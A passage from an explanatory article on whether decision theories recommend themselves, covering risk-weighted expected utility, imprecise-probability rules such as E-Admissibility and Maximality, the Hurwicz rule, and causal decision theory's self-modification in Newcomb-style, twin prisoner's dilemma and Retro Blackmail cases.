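If she is indifferent between the stocks, adding £1 to each of Risky's payoffs should make her choose it in person. But an extra £1 would hardly change her preference between 1A and 1B, so with a fallback of £1m she would still tell the broker to pick Safe.

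The same construction works for any theory that violates the Independence axiom, which says that if you prefer *A* to *B*, you should also prefer a gamble that gives you *A* with probability *α* and *C* otherwise to the same gamble with *B* in place of *A*. Suppose a theory ranks *A* above *B* but ranks the gamble with *B* above the gamble with *A*. We let *α* be the probability of facing a choice between *A* and *B*, and let *C* be the fallback. The theory then requires picking *A* in person but ranks the strategy of picking *B* higher. This assumes only that the theory ranks gambles by their probabilities and utilities, whether we describe them as lottery tickets or as instructions to a broker.

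### Risk-weighted expected utility

The risk-sensitive theory that philosophers discuss most is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which has the same mathematical form as an earlier theory by the economist John Quiggin. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak describes people as having an attitude to risk in addition to their credences and utilities. She represents this attitude with a risk function *r*, which turns each probability into a weight and rises continuously from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1.

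To evaluate an option, we list its possible utilities from the worst, *u*₁, to the best, *uₙ*. We start with the worst and add each possible improvement, weighted according to the probability of getting at least that much:

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(P(at least *u*₂)) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(P(at least *uₙ*)) × (*uₙ* − *uₙ*₋₁)

If *r*(*x*) = *x*, this is ordinary expected utility. With *r*(*x*) = *x*², a 50% chance of an improvement has a weight of only 0.25, so the agent is risk-averse. A coin toss for 3 or nothing is then worth 0.75, and the agent would rather have 1 for certain.

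Suppose the investor has this squared risk function and her utilities for £0, £1m and £5m are 0, 1 and 2. In person, Safe is worth 1 to her and Risky is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she should choose Risky. With a fallback of £1m, telling the broker to pick Safe is still worth 1, but telling him to pick Risky is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so she should tell him to pick Safe. The 10% chance of an extra unit of utility adds 0.01, which is less than the 0.0199 she loses from the 1% chance of getting nothing.

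The squared function produces no conflict when the fallback is £0. Each instruction is then worth 0.11² times what the corresponding stock is worth in person, so the instructions rank in the same order as the stocks.

The theory can also undermine itself when there is no fallback and the agent is unsure which of two ordinary problems will come up. *Self-recommending decision theories* gives this example, in which the problems are equally likely, the states are equally likely, and the risk function is again *x*²:

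| Problem | Option | State 1 | State 2 | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 3 | 6 | 3.75 |
| First | B | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Second | C | 4 | 19 | 7.75 |
| Second | D | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |

Risk-weighted theory requires choosing A in the first problem and C in the second. But picking A and C has a risk-weighted value of 4.875, while picking B and D has a value of 5.125. The value of C depends heavily on its payoff of 19. If the agent is certain to face the second problem, that payoff has a probability of 1/2 and a weight of 1/4. If the agent has only a 50% chance of facing it, the payoff's probability halves to 1/4, but its weight falls to 1/16, a quarter of what it was. Under expected utility theory, the weight would also halve.

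A related conflict concerns how to break ties. With the squared risk function, a coin toss for 4 or nothing is worth exactly as much as getting 1 for certain, but flipping a second coin to choose between them is worth only 0.75. Doody (2023) points out in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking* that risk-weighted theory often permits either of two options while forbidding a risk-averse agent to let a coin decide between them.

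### How much of our uncertainty causes trouble?

The probabilities of 11% and 89% in the Allais case were chosen to produce the conflict. A defender of risk-weighted theory could reply that nobody is uncertain in quite that way about which decisions they will face. Someone whose actual uncertainty produces no conflict might not care that other probabilities would produce one.

If you are certain which problem you will face, choosing a strategy amounts to choosing an option, so risk-weighted theory endorses its own pick. No theorem could therefore show that the theory undermines itself under every kind of uncertainty. For more realistic kinds of uncertainty, Pettigrew and colleagues have no general theorem and rely on calculations for particular cases.

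In his 2023 draft, Pettigrew considered an agent who will choose between two options and has a credence of 0.3 in one of two possible states. Each of the four utilities is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The risk functions have the form *r*(*x*) = *xᵏ*, where an exponent *k* above 1 means risk aversion and one below 1 means risk seeking. He asked which exponents the agent would expect to do better than their own.

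| Agent's exponent | Exponents the agent ranks above it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | between 0.5 and 1.1 |
| 0.7 | between 0.7 and 1.03 |
| 1 (expected utility) | none |
| 1.5 | between 1.05 and 1.5 |
| 2 | between 1.2 and 2 |

The agents who aren't neutral about risk would all prefer a less extreme exponent. The two risk-seeking agents would even prefer expected utility theory, whose exponent is 1, but the two risk-averse agents would not. In *More on self-recommending decision theories*, a follow-up to Pettigrew's original post, agents with some exponents close to 1 at first seemed to prefer their own, but only because the exponents being compared were too far apart. A finer comparison found exponents in between that these agents would prefer.

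The 2025 article extends the calculations to credences from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and to fifteen exponents from 0.5 to 2, excluding 1. The utilities follow one of 25 beta distributions, which can spread probability evenly between 0 and 1 or concentrate it in one region. In all 3,375 combinations, the agent strictly prefers some strategy that their own theory forbids, and a slightly different exponent always produces such a strategy.

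An agent sometimes prefers a more extreme exponent than her own. Suppose Alice can again buy a rain ticket at a random price between 0 and 1, but now has a credence of 0.5 in rain. With the squared risk function she values the ticket at 0.25, so she buys it at any lower price. Before she knows the price, however, this strategy is worth about −0.017 to her, and she would do better by never buying. The strategy gives her a 1/8 chance of gaining and a 1/8 chance of losing, but her risk function gives the gain a weight of 1/64 and the loss a weight of 15/64. The 2023 draft has similar cases in which an agent with an exponent of 2 would rather use 2.1.

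Pettigrew's handout claims, slightly too strongly, that when the price of such a bet is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, nobody with a non-neutral risk function endorses their own rule, whatever their credence. One counterexample is a risk function that leaves probabilities unchanged except for tiny, mirror-image distortions near 0.1 and 0.9. With this function and a credence of 0.5, Alice would buy at any price below 0.5, and she would rank no other cut-off higher.

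In his abstract for the University of Oxford's *John Locke Lectures* (2025), Pettigrew goes further and calls every rival to expected utility theory a suboptimal guide by its own standards. The published calculations support a narrower claim, because they cover problems with two options and two states and mostly use power functions. Even so, they make it hard to dismiss the Allais case as a fluke, since a defender of a rival theory would have to explain why people's uncertainty about future decisions is unlike all of these distributions.

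### How the test differs from a money pump

Critics of rivals to expected utility theory often use money pumps. A money pump is a series of choices that the theory recommends one by one but that together leave the agent worse off, whatever happens, than another available series would have. Pettigrew's 2023 draft describes one for maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes. You first choose between 1 for certain and a gamble that gives 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. Then you choose between 1 for certain and a gamble that gives 0 if it rains and 3 if it doesn't. Maximin requires you to take the certain 1 both times, for a total of 2, but taking both gambles would have given you 3 whether or not it rained.

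Pettigrew doesn't think the money pump refutes maximin, which might do better with other series of choices. Since there is no neutral standard for weighing its failures against its successes, he uses maximin itself to weigh them. Maximin still endorses its own use.

Risk-weighted theory can also be exploitable while endorsing itself. In a case from the handout, a very risk-averse agent has the risk function *r*(*x*) = *x*³ and a credence of 0.5 that a tennis player will win. A bookmaker offers to sell the agent a bet for £1 that pays £3 if the player wins. A second bookmaker then offers the same terms on the player losing. Buying both bets guarantees a profit of £1, but the agent values each at −1 + 0.5³ × 3 = −0.625 and declines both.

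Now suppose there is an even chance that the second bet will also be on the player winning, and the agent must respond to the first offer before finding out. The best alternative to declining everything is to buy the first bet, then buy the second only if it is on the player losing. By the agent's standard, this is worth −0.14, because half the time the agent would be left with only the first bet, while declining everything is worth 0. The agent therefore endorses a strategy that sometimes gives up a guaranteed profit, because it avoids risks that matter more to the agent.

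The test of self-recommendation also avoids two standard replies to money pump arguments, because the agent faces only one of the possible decision problems and makes only one choice in it. The first reply is that a series of choices can turn out badly without anyone being irrational, because a different "time-slice" of the person makes each choice. The second is that the payoffs from separate bets may not simply add up.

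### Limiting the theory or changing the credences

A defender might say that risk-weighted theory is meant for choosing ordinary options, not strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that its proponents present it as a theory of all decisions. The restriction would also be hard to justify, because telling the broker to pick Risky has exactly the same probabilities and payoffs as Allais's gamble 1B. Anyone who accepts the theory's ranking of the gambles but not of the instructions has to explain the relevant difference.

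Another way to avoid the conflict is to change how people update. The conflict in the Allais case depends on the investor keeping her credence of 1/11 that the company will go bust when she learns she will have to choose. If she became more pessimistic on learning this, she might choose Safe in person too, and so follow the strategy she endorsed. With the squared risk function and the utilities above, her credence would have to rise from about 9% to more than 29%, even though she thinks getting the choice has nothing to do with the company's prospects.

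This proposal is less arbitrary than it sounds. As Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow have pointed out, several standard arguments for conditionalizing assume that rational people maximise expected utility, and someone who rejects that assumption may need a different way of updating. Still, Pettigrew and colleagues think the proposal is hard to accept, because it makes the investor's beliefs about a company depend on how she feels about risk and on what her broker would otherwise have given her.

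### Choosing a plan and sticking to it

The most developed reply comes from work on how people with risk-sensitive preferences should choose over time. Buchak describes three approaches. A naive chooser takes whatever looks best now, without considering their past or future preferences. A sophisticated chooser predicts their own later choices and plans with those choices in mind. A resolute chooser settles on a plan and carries it out, even if they come to prefer something else.

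Buchak agrees that naive choosers can be irrational, but defends the other two approaches. Rachael Briggs had objected to sophisticated choice with a case about Rhoda, who follows Buchak's theory with the squared risk function. Rhoda prefers one of Allais's gambles to another. Before she chooses, someone offers her a small bonus together with information about the lottery. She foresees that the information would lead her to choose the gamble she now likes less, so she declines both. Yet if she had accepted them and then chosen the gamble she now prefers, she would have had the bonus as well.

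Buchak replies that this better result was never available to Rhoda at any one time. If we think of a person as a series of time-slices, the Rhoda who decides about the information can't also make the later choice. Both time-slices would like the better result, but each does the best she can given what the other will do. Two separate people can miss a better result in the same way without either being irrational.

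This may excuse Rhoda for losing the bonus, but it doesn't make her theory self-recommending. A sophisticated investor in the Allais case still thinks it would be better to pick Safe, but expects to pick Risky when the time comes. Her foresight only gives her a reason to leave binding instructions with the broker.

Resolute choice removes the conflict. If the investor decides on Safe before she knows whether the choice will come up, and then keeps to that plan, she does what she wanted the broker to do. Edward McClennen defended this approach in 1990. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, reached a similar result without asking people to act against their current preferences. He argued that a risk someone has already run has been consumed, but can still matter to what they should do next. An investor who thinks this way will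 prefer Safe when the choice comes up, because of the £1m she could have had without choosing.

For both Machina and McClennen, what the investor should choose depends on things that can no longer happen. She should choose Safe if the fallback was £1m but Risky if it was £0, because the squared function then recommends planning on Risky, even though the stocks and her credences about them are the same in both cases. People who find Allais's preferences reasonable may welcome this, since they already think a small risk of getting nothing matters more when the alternative is being rich for certain.

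It is harder to say which plan the investor should follow if she never made one. She could work out what she would have planned before the choice came up, but her credences about which decisions she would face probably changed between last year and last week, and may have favoured different strategies at those times. Buchak allows that a resolute plan could come from a person's earliest preferences or from a compromise among their preferences at different times. Unless the theory specifies which of these to use, it doesn't determine which stock the investor should choose.

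## What if a theory permits several options or uses no exact probabilities?

Expected utility theory and its risk-sensitive rivals both start from exact credences, and they usually permit only one option. But someone who knows little about the weather might judge only that rain is between 20% and 80% likely. We can represent this person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, called a credal set, rather than a single function. Pettigrew's post *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* mentions two reasons to do this. People may not make enough judgements to single out one function, and it may be irrational to try when evidence is sparse or vague.

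### Three rules for credal sets

Each probability function in a credal set gives an option an expected utility, so the option has a range of expected utilities instead of a single one. Decision theorists disagree about how to choose between options with such ranges.

Gamma-Maximin requires the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. E-Admissibility permits an option if at least one function in the set ranks it highest or joint highest. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) credits this rule to Isaac Levi. Maximality forbids an option only if every function in the set ranks the same alternative above it.

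Each of the three rules gives a different verdict on the following choice, where *p* is the probability of rain and the credal set contains every value of *p* from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Option | Rain | Dry | Expected utility | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | 1 | 0 | *p* | 0.2 |
| Bet on dry weather | 0 | 1 | 1 − *p* | 0.2 |
| Take a fixed sum | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

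Gamma-Maximin requires the fixed sum. E-Admissibility forbids it because, whatever *p* is, one of the bets is worth at least 0.5. Maximality permits all three options, because neither bet is better than the fixed sum for every value of *p*.

If the set contains only one probability function, all three rules agree with expected utility theory. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) notes this for E-Admissibility and Maximality, which also agree with each other whenever there are only two options. Gamma-Maximin usually picks one option however uncertain the agent is, and critics consider it too cautious.

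### Strong and weak self-undermining

If a theory permits several options, more than one picking strategy is compatible with it, and the theory may forbid some of them. *Lecture 4* (Pettigrew 2025) calls a theory *strongly self-recommending* if it permits every strategy compatible with it, *weakly self-undermining* if it forbids some of these strategies, and *strongly self-undermining* if it forbids them all. If your theory forbids only some of them, you would be happy to let some people who share your theory and beliefs choose for you, but not others.

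Expected utility theory is strongly self-recommending, because the agent doesn't care how someone else breaks ties. In the Allais case, a theory is strongly self-undermining if it requires the agent to choose Risky in person but to prefer instructions to pick Safe.

### Gamma-Maximin and the Ellsberg case

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case that people often use to motivate imprecise credences. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball. Pettigrew and colleagues consider two decision problems based on the draw. These are Ellsberg's originals with £1 added to every payoff of 1F and 2E. We can count utility in pounds.

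| Problem | Option | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1E | £10 | £0 | £0 | 3.33 |
| First | 1F | £1 | £11 | £1 | 1 |
| Second | 2E | £11 | £1 | £11 | 4.33 |
| Second | 2F | £0 | £10 | £10 | 6.67 |

Many people choose 1E and 2F, the bets whose chances they know, and Gamma-Maximin requires both choices. Expected utility theory can't permit both, because it permits 1E only if the probability of black is at most 7/30, and 2F only if that probability is at least 13/30.

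Now suppose the agent will face just one of these problems and thinks each is equally likely. If the ball is red, the strategy of picking 1E and 2F brings £10 in the first problem and nothing in the second, for an average of £5. The average is also £5 if the ball is black or yellow. The opposite strategy, 1F and 2E, averages £6 whatever the colour. Every function in the credal set therefore expects the opposite strategy to do better by £1. Gamma-Maximin forbids the only strategy that is compatible with it, so it is strongly self-undermining here. (Pettigrew's handout lists it only as sometimes weakly self-undermining, but this case meets his definition of the strong kind.)

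The opposite strategy does well because the agent's uncertainty about which problem they face acts as a hedge. A black ball adds £10 to the payoff of 1F and takes £10 off the payoff of 2E, so if the two problems are equally likely, the unknown number of black balls doesn't affect the strategy's expected payoff. With these payoffs, Gamma-Maximin recommends the opposite strategy whenever the first problem's probability is between 35% and 65%. Outside that range, it recommends its own choices.

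The same thing can happen with a wide spread of possible decisions. Suppose Alice's credal set contains every probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.8. She will be able either to buy or to sell a rain ticket, with equal chances of each, at a random price between 0 and 1. Gamma-Maximin has her buy only below 0.2 and sell only above 0.8. Whatever the probability of rain, this strategy has an expected value of 0.08, while acting on a credence of exactly 0.5 would have an expected value of 0.125. But if Alice knew that she would only be buying, Gamma-Maximin would endorse its own strategy, which is then the same as acting on a credence of 0.2.

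### Why E-Admissibility forbids tossing a coin

Suppose Alice follows E-Admissibility and can only buy the ticket, not sell it. She must buy it at any price below 0.2 and decline it at any price above 0.8. Between those prices she may do either, so she decides to toss a coin.

If the probability of rain is *p*, her purchases below 0.2 are worth 0.2*p* − 0.02. Buying half the time at prices between 0.2 and 0.8 is worth 0.3*p* − 0.15. The total is 0.5*p* − 0.17.

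If she instead acted on a credence of 0.5, she would buy at any price below 0.5. This strategy would be worth 0.5*p* − 0.125, which is 0.045 more than the coin-tossing strategy for every *p* in her credal set. She buys the ticket half the time with either strategy, so she is equally likely to win. But when she buys, she pays an average of 0.34 if she uses the coin and 0.25 if she doesn't. E-Admissibility therefore forbids the coin-tossing strategy, although it permits everything the coin could lead her to do at any given price.

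Alice can use a probability other than the midpoint of her credal set. E-Admissibility also permits her to buy at every price below 0.3, because that strategy ranks highest under the function that gives rain a probability of 0.3.

Pettigrew and colleagues prove a general result for agents who treat the decision problem they face as independent of the state of the world. E-Admissibility permits a strategy if and only if, for some single function in the credal set, the agent is certain that the strategy will pick an option with the highest expected utility according to that function. A similar result holds without independence if the agent first conditionalizes on which problem has come up.

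E-Admissibility is therefore never strongly self-undermining under these assumptions, because an agent can always choose one probability function and follow it throughout. But it is often weakly self-undermining. In the Ellsberg case it permits all four bets, but if each problem has some chance of coming up, it forbids the strategy of picking 1E and 2F. Each of the other three combinations is optimal for some probability of black.

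Random picking can fail even if the agent knows which problem is coming. Suppose Alice's credal set contains only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and the ticket costs 0.5. Declining is best at 0.2 and buying is best at 0.8, so E-Admissibility permits either. But tossing a coin to decide isn't best at either probability, so E-Admissibility forbids it. If the set also included 0.5, all three options would be equally good at that probability, so E-Admissibility would permit the toss.

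### Maximality needs stronger assumptions

Maximality also permits any strategy that follows a single function in the set. But it forbids a strategy only if the same alternative has higher expected utility under every function, so it sometimes permits other strategies too. For example, if the first Ellsberg problem has a probability of only 10%, Maximality permits all four combinations, while E-Admissibility still forbids 1E with 2F.

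Pettigrew and colleagues show that this extra freedom disappears if the agent has precise credences about which decision problem will come up and is certain that, whichever probability function we use to evaluate the options, the problem will have a single best option. Maximality then permits only strategies that almost surely make the same choices as maximizing expected utility with a single probability function.

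Alice's random ticket price meets the second condition, because the chance that the price exactly equals any given probability of rain is zero. The proof adapts a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald. Under these conditions, if a strategy doesn't match expected utility for any probability function, another strategy does better on average in every state of the world. For instance, Alice's coin-tossing strategy is worth 0.33 if it rains and −0.17 if it stays dry, while acting on a credence of 0.5 is worth 0.375 and −0.125.

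A defender of Maximality can reply that Alice has no precise credences about how she will pick. She might, for example, toss a coin whose bias she doesn't know. Each function in her credal set would still rank some exact strategy above the coin, but the functions disagree about which one, so Maximality can permit the coin. E-Admissibility can forbid an option without such agreement, and on the most natural extension to these cases it forbids the coin. Pettigrew and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone would carry out an imprecise strategy, and the defence also fails if Alice learns the coin's bias.

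### How the claim changed between 2022 and 2025

Pettigrew at first thought that these rules failed outright. In *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities*, he considered an agent whose probabilities for one of two states range from 0.3 to 0.4. The agent will face a random problem with three options and will pick at random among those the theory permits. Every imprecise rule he tried ranked expected utility theory with a credence of 0.35 above itself.

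In a 2023 draft, Pettigrew extended the calculations to other credal sets. Of the six rules he examined, only one always recommended itself, which was to maximise expected utility using the midpoint of one's probability range. With one credal set and three options, Maximality recommended E-Admissibility over itself. Pettigrew concluded that E-Admissibility and Maximality were impermissible by their own standards.

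These calculations assumed that when a theory permits several options, something unrelated to their merits settles which one the agent picks. They therefore tested the theory together with an arbitrary way of using it. The 2025 article separates the two, and Pettigrew and colleagues now say that popular imprecise rules "never straightforwardly undermine themselves". (The article still counts Gamma-Maximin as self-undermining.)

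The weaker claim is better supported. Someone who follows E-Admissibility and always buys at prices below 0.5 does nothing that the theory forbids, either when buying or when choosing a strategy. Defenders have to give up the idea that people may choose however they like when the theory permits several options.

If we try to save that idea by valuing a theory according to the best option it permits, the best theory will be one that permits everything. Another suggestion is to seek more evidence or ask an expert when several options remain open. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that if people can do this, it should have been among their options from the start.

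### Does coordination turn an imprecise theory into expected utility theory?

Permissivists about credences think that the same evidence can make several precise credences rational. A permissive version of expected utility theory lets Alice adopt any credence in rain from 0.2 to 0.8, and then requires her to act on it. E-Admissibility lets her keep the whole range, but if she plans ahead, it requires her choices to match one credence in that range.

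The two views treat arbitrary choices alike. In *Lecture 2* (2025), Pettigrew argues that permissivists shouldn't choose their credences at random. If Alice tosses a coin to choose between credences of 0.2 and 0.8, her expected squared error is 0.34 whether or not it rains. With a credence of 0.5, it would be 0.25. He also thinks that each switch between permitted credences can be rational even when a strategy of switching is not. Similarly, E-Admissibility permits Alice to decline the ticket at 0.3 and permits her to buy it at 0.7, but forbids a strategy of doing both.

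Pettigrew and colleagues point to a remaining difference in how people see their options. If Alice has a credence of exactly 0.5, she is indifferent to a ticket priced at 0.5, and any discount should make her buy it. If she has a credal set, she may find buying and declining impossible to compare, even at a discounted price of 0.45. She might still plan to buy at 0.45, but only because she has to coordinate her picks, not because she has discovered that her credence was 0.5 all along.

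It may seem odd for Alice to coordinate her choices across possible prices when she will only ever face one. A defender of E-Admissibility can answer that a reason to reject a whole strategy need not be a reason to reject any single choice in it. This explains how the theory can be consistent, but it gives someone who faces a price without a plan no reason to consider the prices they might have faced.

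Coordination also creates a problem for people who adopted imprecise credences because of the Ellsberg case. *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) examines rules by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud. Under Moss's rule, for example, an agent identifies with one function in the credal set, acts on it, and only rarely changes to another. All three rules stop people from turning down a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit. But for the same reason, they can't justify choosing both of the bets with known chances in a version of the Ellsberg case, even if the bets depend on separate draws from the urn.

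Defenders of imprecise credences could decide that those choices are irrational after all, but Bradley notes that this would weaken their case. He doesn't think this is a reason to return to precise credences, which can't justify the choices either. Credal sets might still best represent the beliefs of someone with little evidence. In that case, a coordinated imprecise theory allows different beliefs and comparisons from permissive expected utility theory, but almost the same plans.

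### Rules that use no probabilities

Some decision rules are meant for people who can't assign even a range of probabilities. Maximin is one. Leonid Hurwicz proposed another in 1951, for cases where, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities. The Hurwicz rule gives each option a score:

score = *λ* × best utility + (1 − *λ*) × worst utility

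The number *λ* is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means more optimism. Setting it to 0 gives maximin. For the patient choosing between two medicines, Medicine 1 has utilities of 9 and 3, so it scores 3 + 6*λ*. Medicine 2 has utilities of 10 and 0, so it scores 10*λ*. The rule therefore requires Medicine 2 if *λ* is above 0.75.

Pettigrew's 2023 draft shows that these rules recommend themselves if the agent might face any choice between two options with utilities from 0 to 1. In the actual state of the world, both options might be worth 0, so that every strategy gets 0, or both might be worth 1, so that every strategy gets 1. Every strategy therefore has a worst case of 0, a best case of 1 and a score of *λ*. Since all strategies tie, each rule permits its own.

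This is a very weak endorsement, because each rule also permits every other strategy, including always picking the option that the rule forbids when applied directly to a choice. Maximin has the further flaw of permitting an option worth 0 in one state and 0.5 in the other when an alternative is worth 0 and 1. Pettigrew repairs this by banning any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The repaired rule still recommends itself, because a strategy that was never worse and sometimes better would have to improve on one of the rule's picks in the same way, and the ban excludes picks that can be improved on like that. But it also permits strategies that make choices it forbids. Applied directly, it requires a guaranteed 0.5 over an option worth 0.4 or 0.6, yet it permits a strategy that picks the latter.

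Maximin also recommends itself under less extreme ignorance. If any state of the world could occur with any decision problem, a strategy's worst case is the worst outcome that any of its choices could produce. In each problem, maximin chooses an option whose worst case is as good as possible, so no strategy has a better worst case overall.

The Hurwicz rule is less secure. Suppose the patient has a *λ* of 0.8, which gives Medicine 1 a score of 7.8 and Medicine 2 a score of 8. In person, the rule requires Medicine 2. Now suppose the pharmacy might instead have only a perfect cure, worth 10 whichever illness the patient has. The strategy of picking Medicine 1 if the original two are on offer has a best case of 10 and a worst case of 3, for a score of 8.6. Picking Medicine 2 in that situation still gives a strategy with a score of 8, so the rule is strongly self-undermining with just these two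 possibilities.

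## Would a causal decision theorist choose to remain one?

The proof that expected utility theory recommends itself assumes that the agent will make a single choice and that nobody reacts to how the agent is disposed to choose. Without those assumptions, a theory that maximises expected utility can recommend its own replacement. Causal decision theory (CDT) does so in Newcomb's problem, but only before the predictor examines the agent.

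### The same pill before and after the prediction

Suppose a causal decision theorist will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Tonight she can pay $100 for a pill that will make her take only the opaque box. The predictor will examine her in the morning, after the pill has taken effect.

As before, a one-boxer can expect $990,000 from this predictor and a two-boxer $11,000. If she buys the pill, she expects $989,900 after paying for it, $978,900 more than if she doesn't. Taking the pill causes the difference, so under CDT she should buy it.

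If she finds the pill only after the predictor has acted, taking it can no longer affect what is in the box. The pill would cost her $100 and make her leave $1,000 behind, so according to CDT she should refuse it.

The pill gains her $978,900 if the predictor hasn't examined her yet and loses her $1,100 if it has. If she doesn't know which is true, she should buy the pill as long as the chance that she is in time is above about 0.11%.

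Her values stay the same throughout. An agent who commits to leaving the transparent box behind by some means other than the pill may pay twice. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes an agent who pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot them unless they leave that box behind. Once the predictor has gone, the agent unexpectedly gets the chance to send the assistant away for another $100, and CDT recommends paying. If the predictor foresaw this, the opaque box is empty and the agent goes home with $800. Someone who took the pill would not pay to undo it, because they would no longer follow CDT.

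### What Skyrms and Meacham claimed

In the 1982 passage that Meacham quotes, Brian Skyrms says only that some rules will recommend themselves "for certain worlds", meaning certain sequences of decision problems, and he names no theory that fails to do so. Whether CDT recommends itself therefore depends on which decision problems its followers expect to face. A follower who is sure that nobody will ever respond to their dispositions has no reason to take the pill.

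Meacham defines self-recommendation relative to a *perspective*, a pair of credences and utilities. A theory recommends itself from a perspective if the plans its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest. To show that CDT can fail to recommend itself, he uses the case of Satan's apple, which involves no predictor. By CDT's own standard, Eve would do much better to follow a rule of stopping after the first 100 pieces than to take them all, since she would stay in Eden and still get nearly all of the apple.

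Meacham's example shows that a causal decision theorist would sometimes prefer another rule, but not which one, because many rules would save Eve. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, asked which rule a causal decision theorist would install if free to choose any. They wanted to know whether an artificial agent that can rewrite its own code would correct the faults in its decision theory by itself.

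### The theory that CDT would install

Suppose that at time *t* an agent who follows CDT can install any rule *R* to govern its later choices. CDT evaluates each rule by the effects of installing it:

value of installing *R* = *P*(*s*₁) × *u*(*R*, *s*₁) + … + *P*(*sₙ*) × *u*(*R*, *sₙ*)

The states *s* describe everything the installation cannot affect. *P* gives the agent's credences at *t*, and *u*(*R*, *s*) is the utility of installing *R* in state *s*.

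Everything that happened before *t* belongs to the states, including any examination or copying of the agent. The effects include the agent's later acts, the forecasts of people who examine it after *t*, and the behaviour of copies they make after *t*. If a rule leads a predictor to fill a box, the money counts in the rule's favour.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that CDT would have the agent act from then on as a causal evaluation made at *t* would have favoured. Someone who keeps following CDT makes a new causal evaluation for each choice, when more of the world is beyond their influence. Their preferences stay the same, but they hold different facts fixed each time. They may therefore reverse an earlier verdict, which CDT recommends preventing.

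This successor theory is often called "Son of CDT". In Arbital's example, an agent rewrites itself at 7am and faces Newcomb's problem later that morning. The successor one-boxes if the predictor scanned the agent's brain at 8am and two-boxes if the scan was at 6am. Its choice depends only on whether the rewrite could have affected the information the predictor used, even if the predictor makes its forecast at 9am in both cases and knows all about the rewrite. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any further agents that the successor creates will also use 7am as the cutoff, however much later it creates them.

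The derivation assumes that other people respond only to what the agent chooses, or would choose. If CDT's followers expected to meet an eccentric millionaire who pays agents for deciding by alphabetical order, CDT might recommend that they adopt that rule instead.

### Two twins, copied at different times

Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents to illustrate how the successor depends on dates. Each agent cares only about its own payoff and must cooperate or defect without communicating.

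| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Let *p* be an agent's credence that its twin will cooperate. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*p*, while defecting has an expected payoff of 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. CDT therefore requires defection whatever *p* is. Since the twins are identical and deterministic, both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 2 by cooperating.

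Now suppose the agent can rewrite itself at 7am, and someone will copy it at 8am. Both twins will follow whatever rule it installs. Installing a cooperative rule yields a payoff of 2 and keeping CDT yields 1, so CDT recommends the change.

Suppose instead that someone copied the agent at 6am, and that both twins can rewrite themselves at 7am. Neither twin's rewrite can affect the other's. If *p* is a twin's credence that the other will install a cooperative rule, then installing a cooperative rule is worth 2*p* to it and installing a rule that defects is worth 2*p* + 1. Both twins therefore install rules that defect in this game, and get 1 each. The payoffs and the agents' preferences are the same as before, and the twins are just as certain to act alike.

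An agent can therefore do worse if it misses an opportunity to rewrite itself. In Soares and Fallenstein's original sequence, the agent has one opportunity before the copying and another after it. CDT recommends adopting a cooperative rule at the first opportunity, but if the agent misses it, CDT recommends against cooperation at the second.

A causal decision theorist can defend treating the twins differently, because an agent can influence a copy that doesn't exist yet but not one that already does. Critics reply that the 6am twins will still make the same choice, so each should consider what happens if both cooperate. This is the original dispute about Newcomb's problem, applied to the choice of a rule instead of an act.

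### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue that the successor's cut-off can be expensive. They begin with an ordinary case of blackmail. A researcher obtains the code of a wealthy artificial agent and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay.

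Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent could commit to refusing before the researcher obtained its code, CDT would recommend doing so, because the researcher would then read the commitment in the code and leave the agent alone. So the successor theory handles this case if the agent installs it in time.

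In Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the agent's original code, from before it made any choices. The agent can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and uses the original code to predict whether the agent will commit to refusing. We can think of the researcher as simulating the agent. The table gives the real agent's payoffs in millions of dollars.

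| | Simulated agent commits | Simulated agent does not commit |
|---|---|---|
| Real agent commits to refusing | 0 | −150 |
| Real agent does not commit | 0 | −100 |

If the simulated agent commits to refusing, the researcher never releases the virus, and the real agent loses nothing whether or not it commits. If the simulated agent doesn't commit, the researcher releases the virus, and a real agent that has committed to refusing loses an extra $50 million. The real agent's decision has no causal effect on the simulated one, so CDT never recommends committing, and recommends against it if there is any chance that the simulated agent won't commit. The simulated agent reasons the same way, so the researcher releases the virus and collects $100 million.

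An agent certain that its simulated version would not commit would even pay to avoid committing. Soares and Fallenstein say it would pay up to $49 million, just under the $50 million it expects the commitment to cost. Yet if both versions had committed, the agent would have lost nothing.

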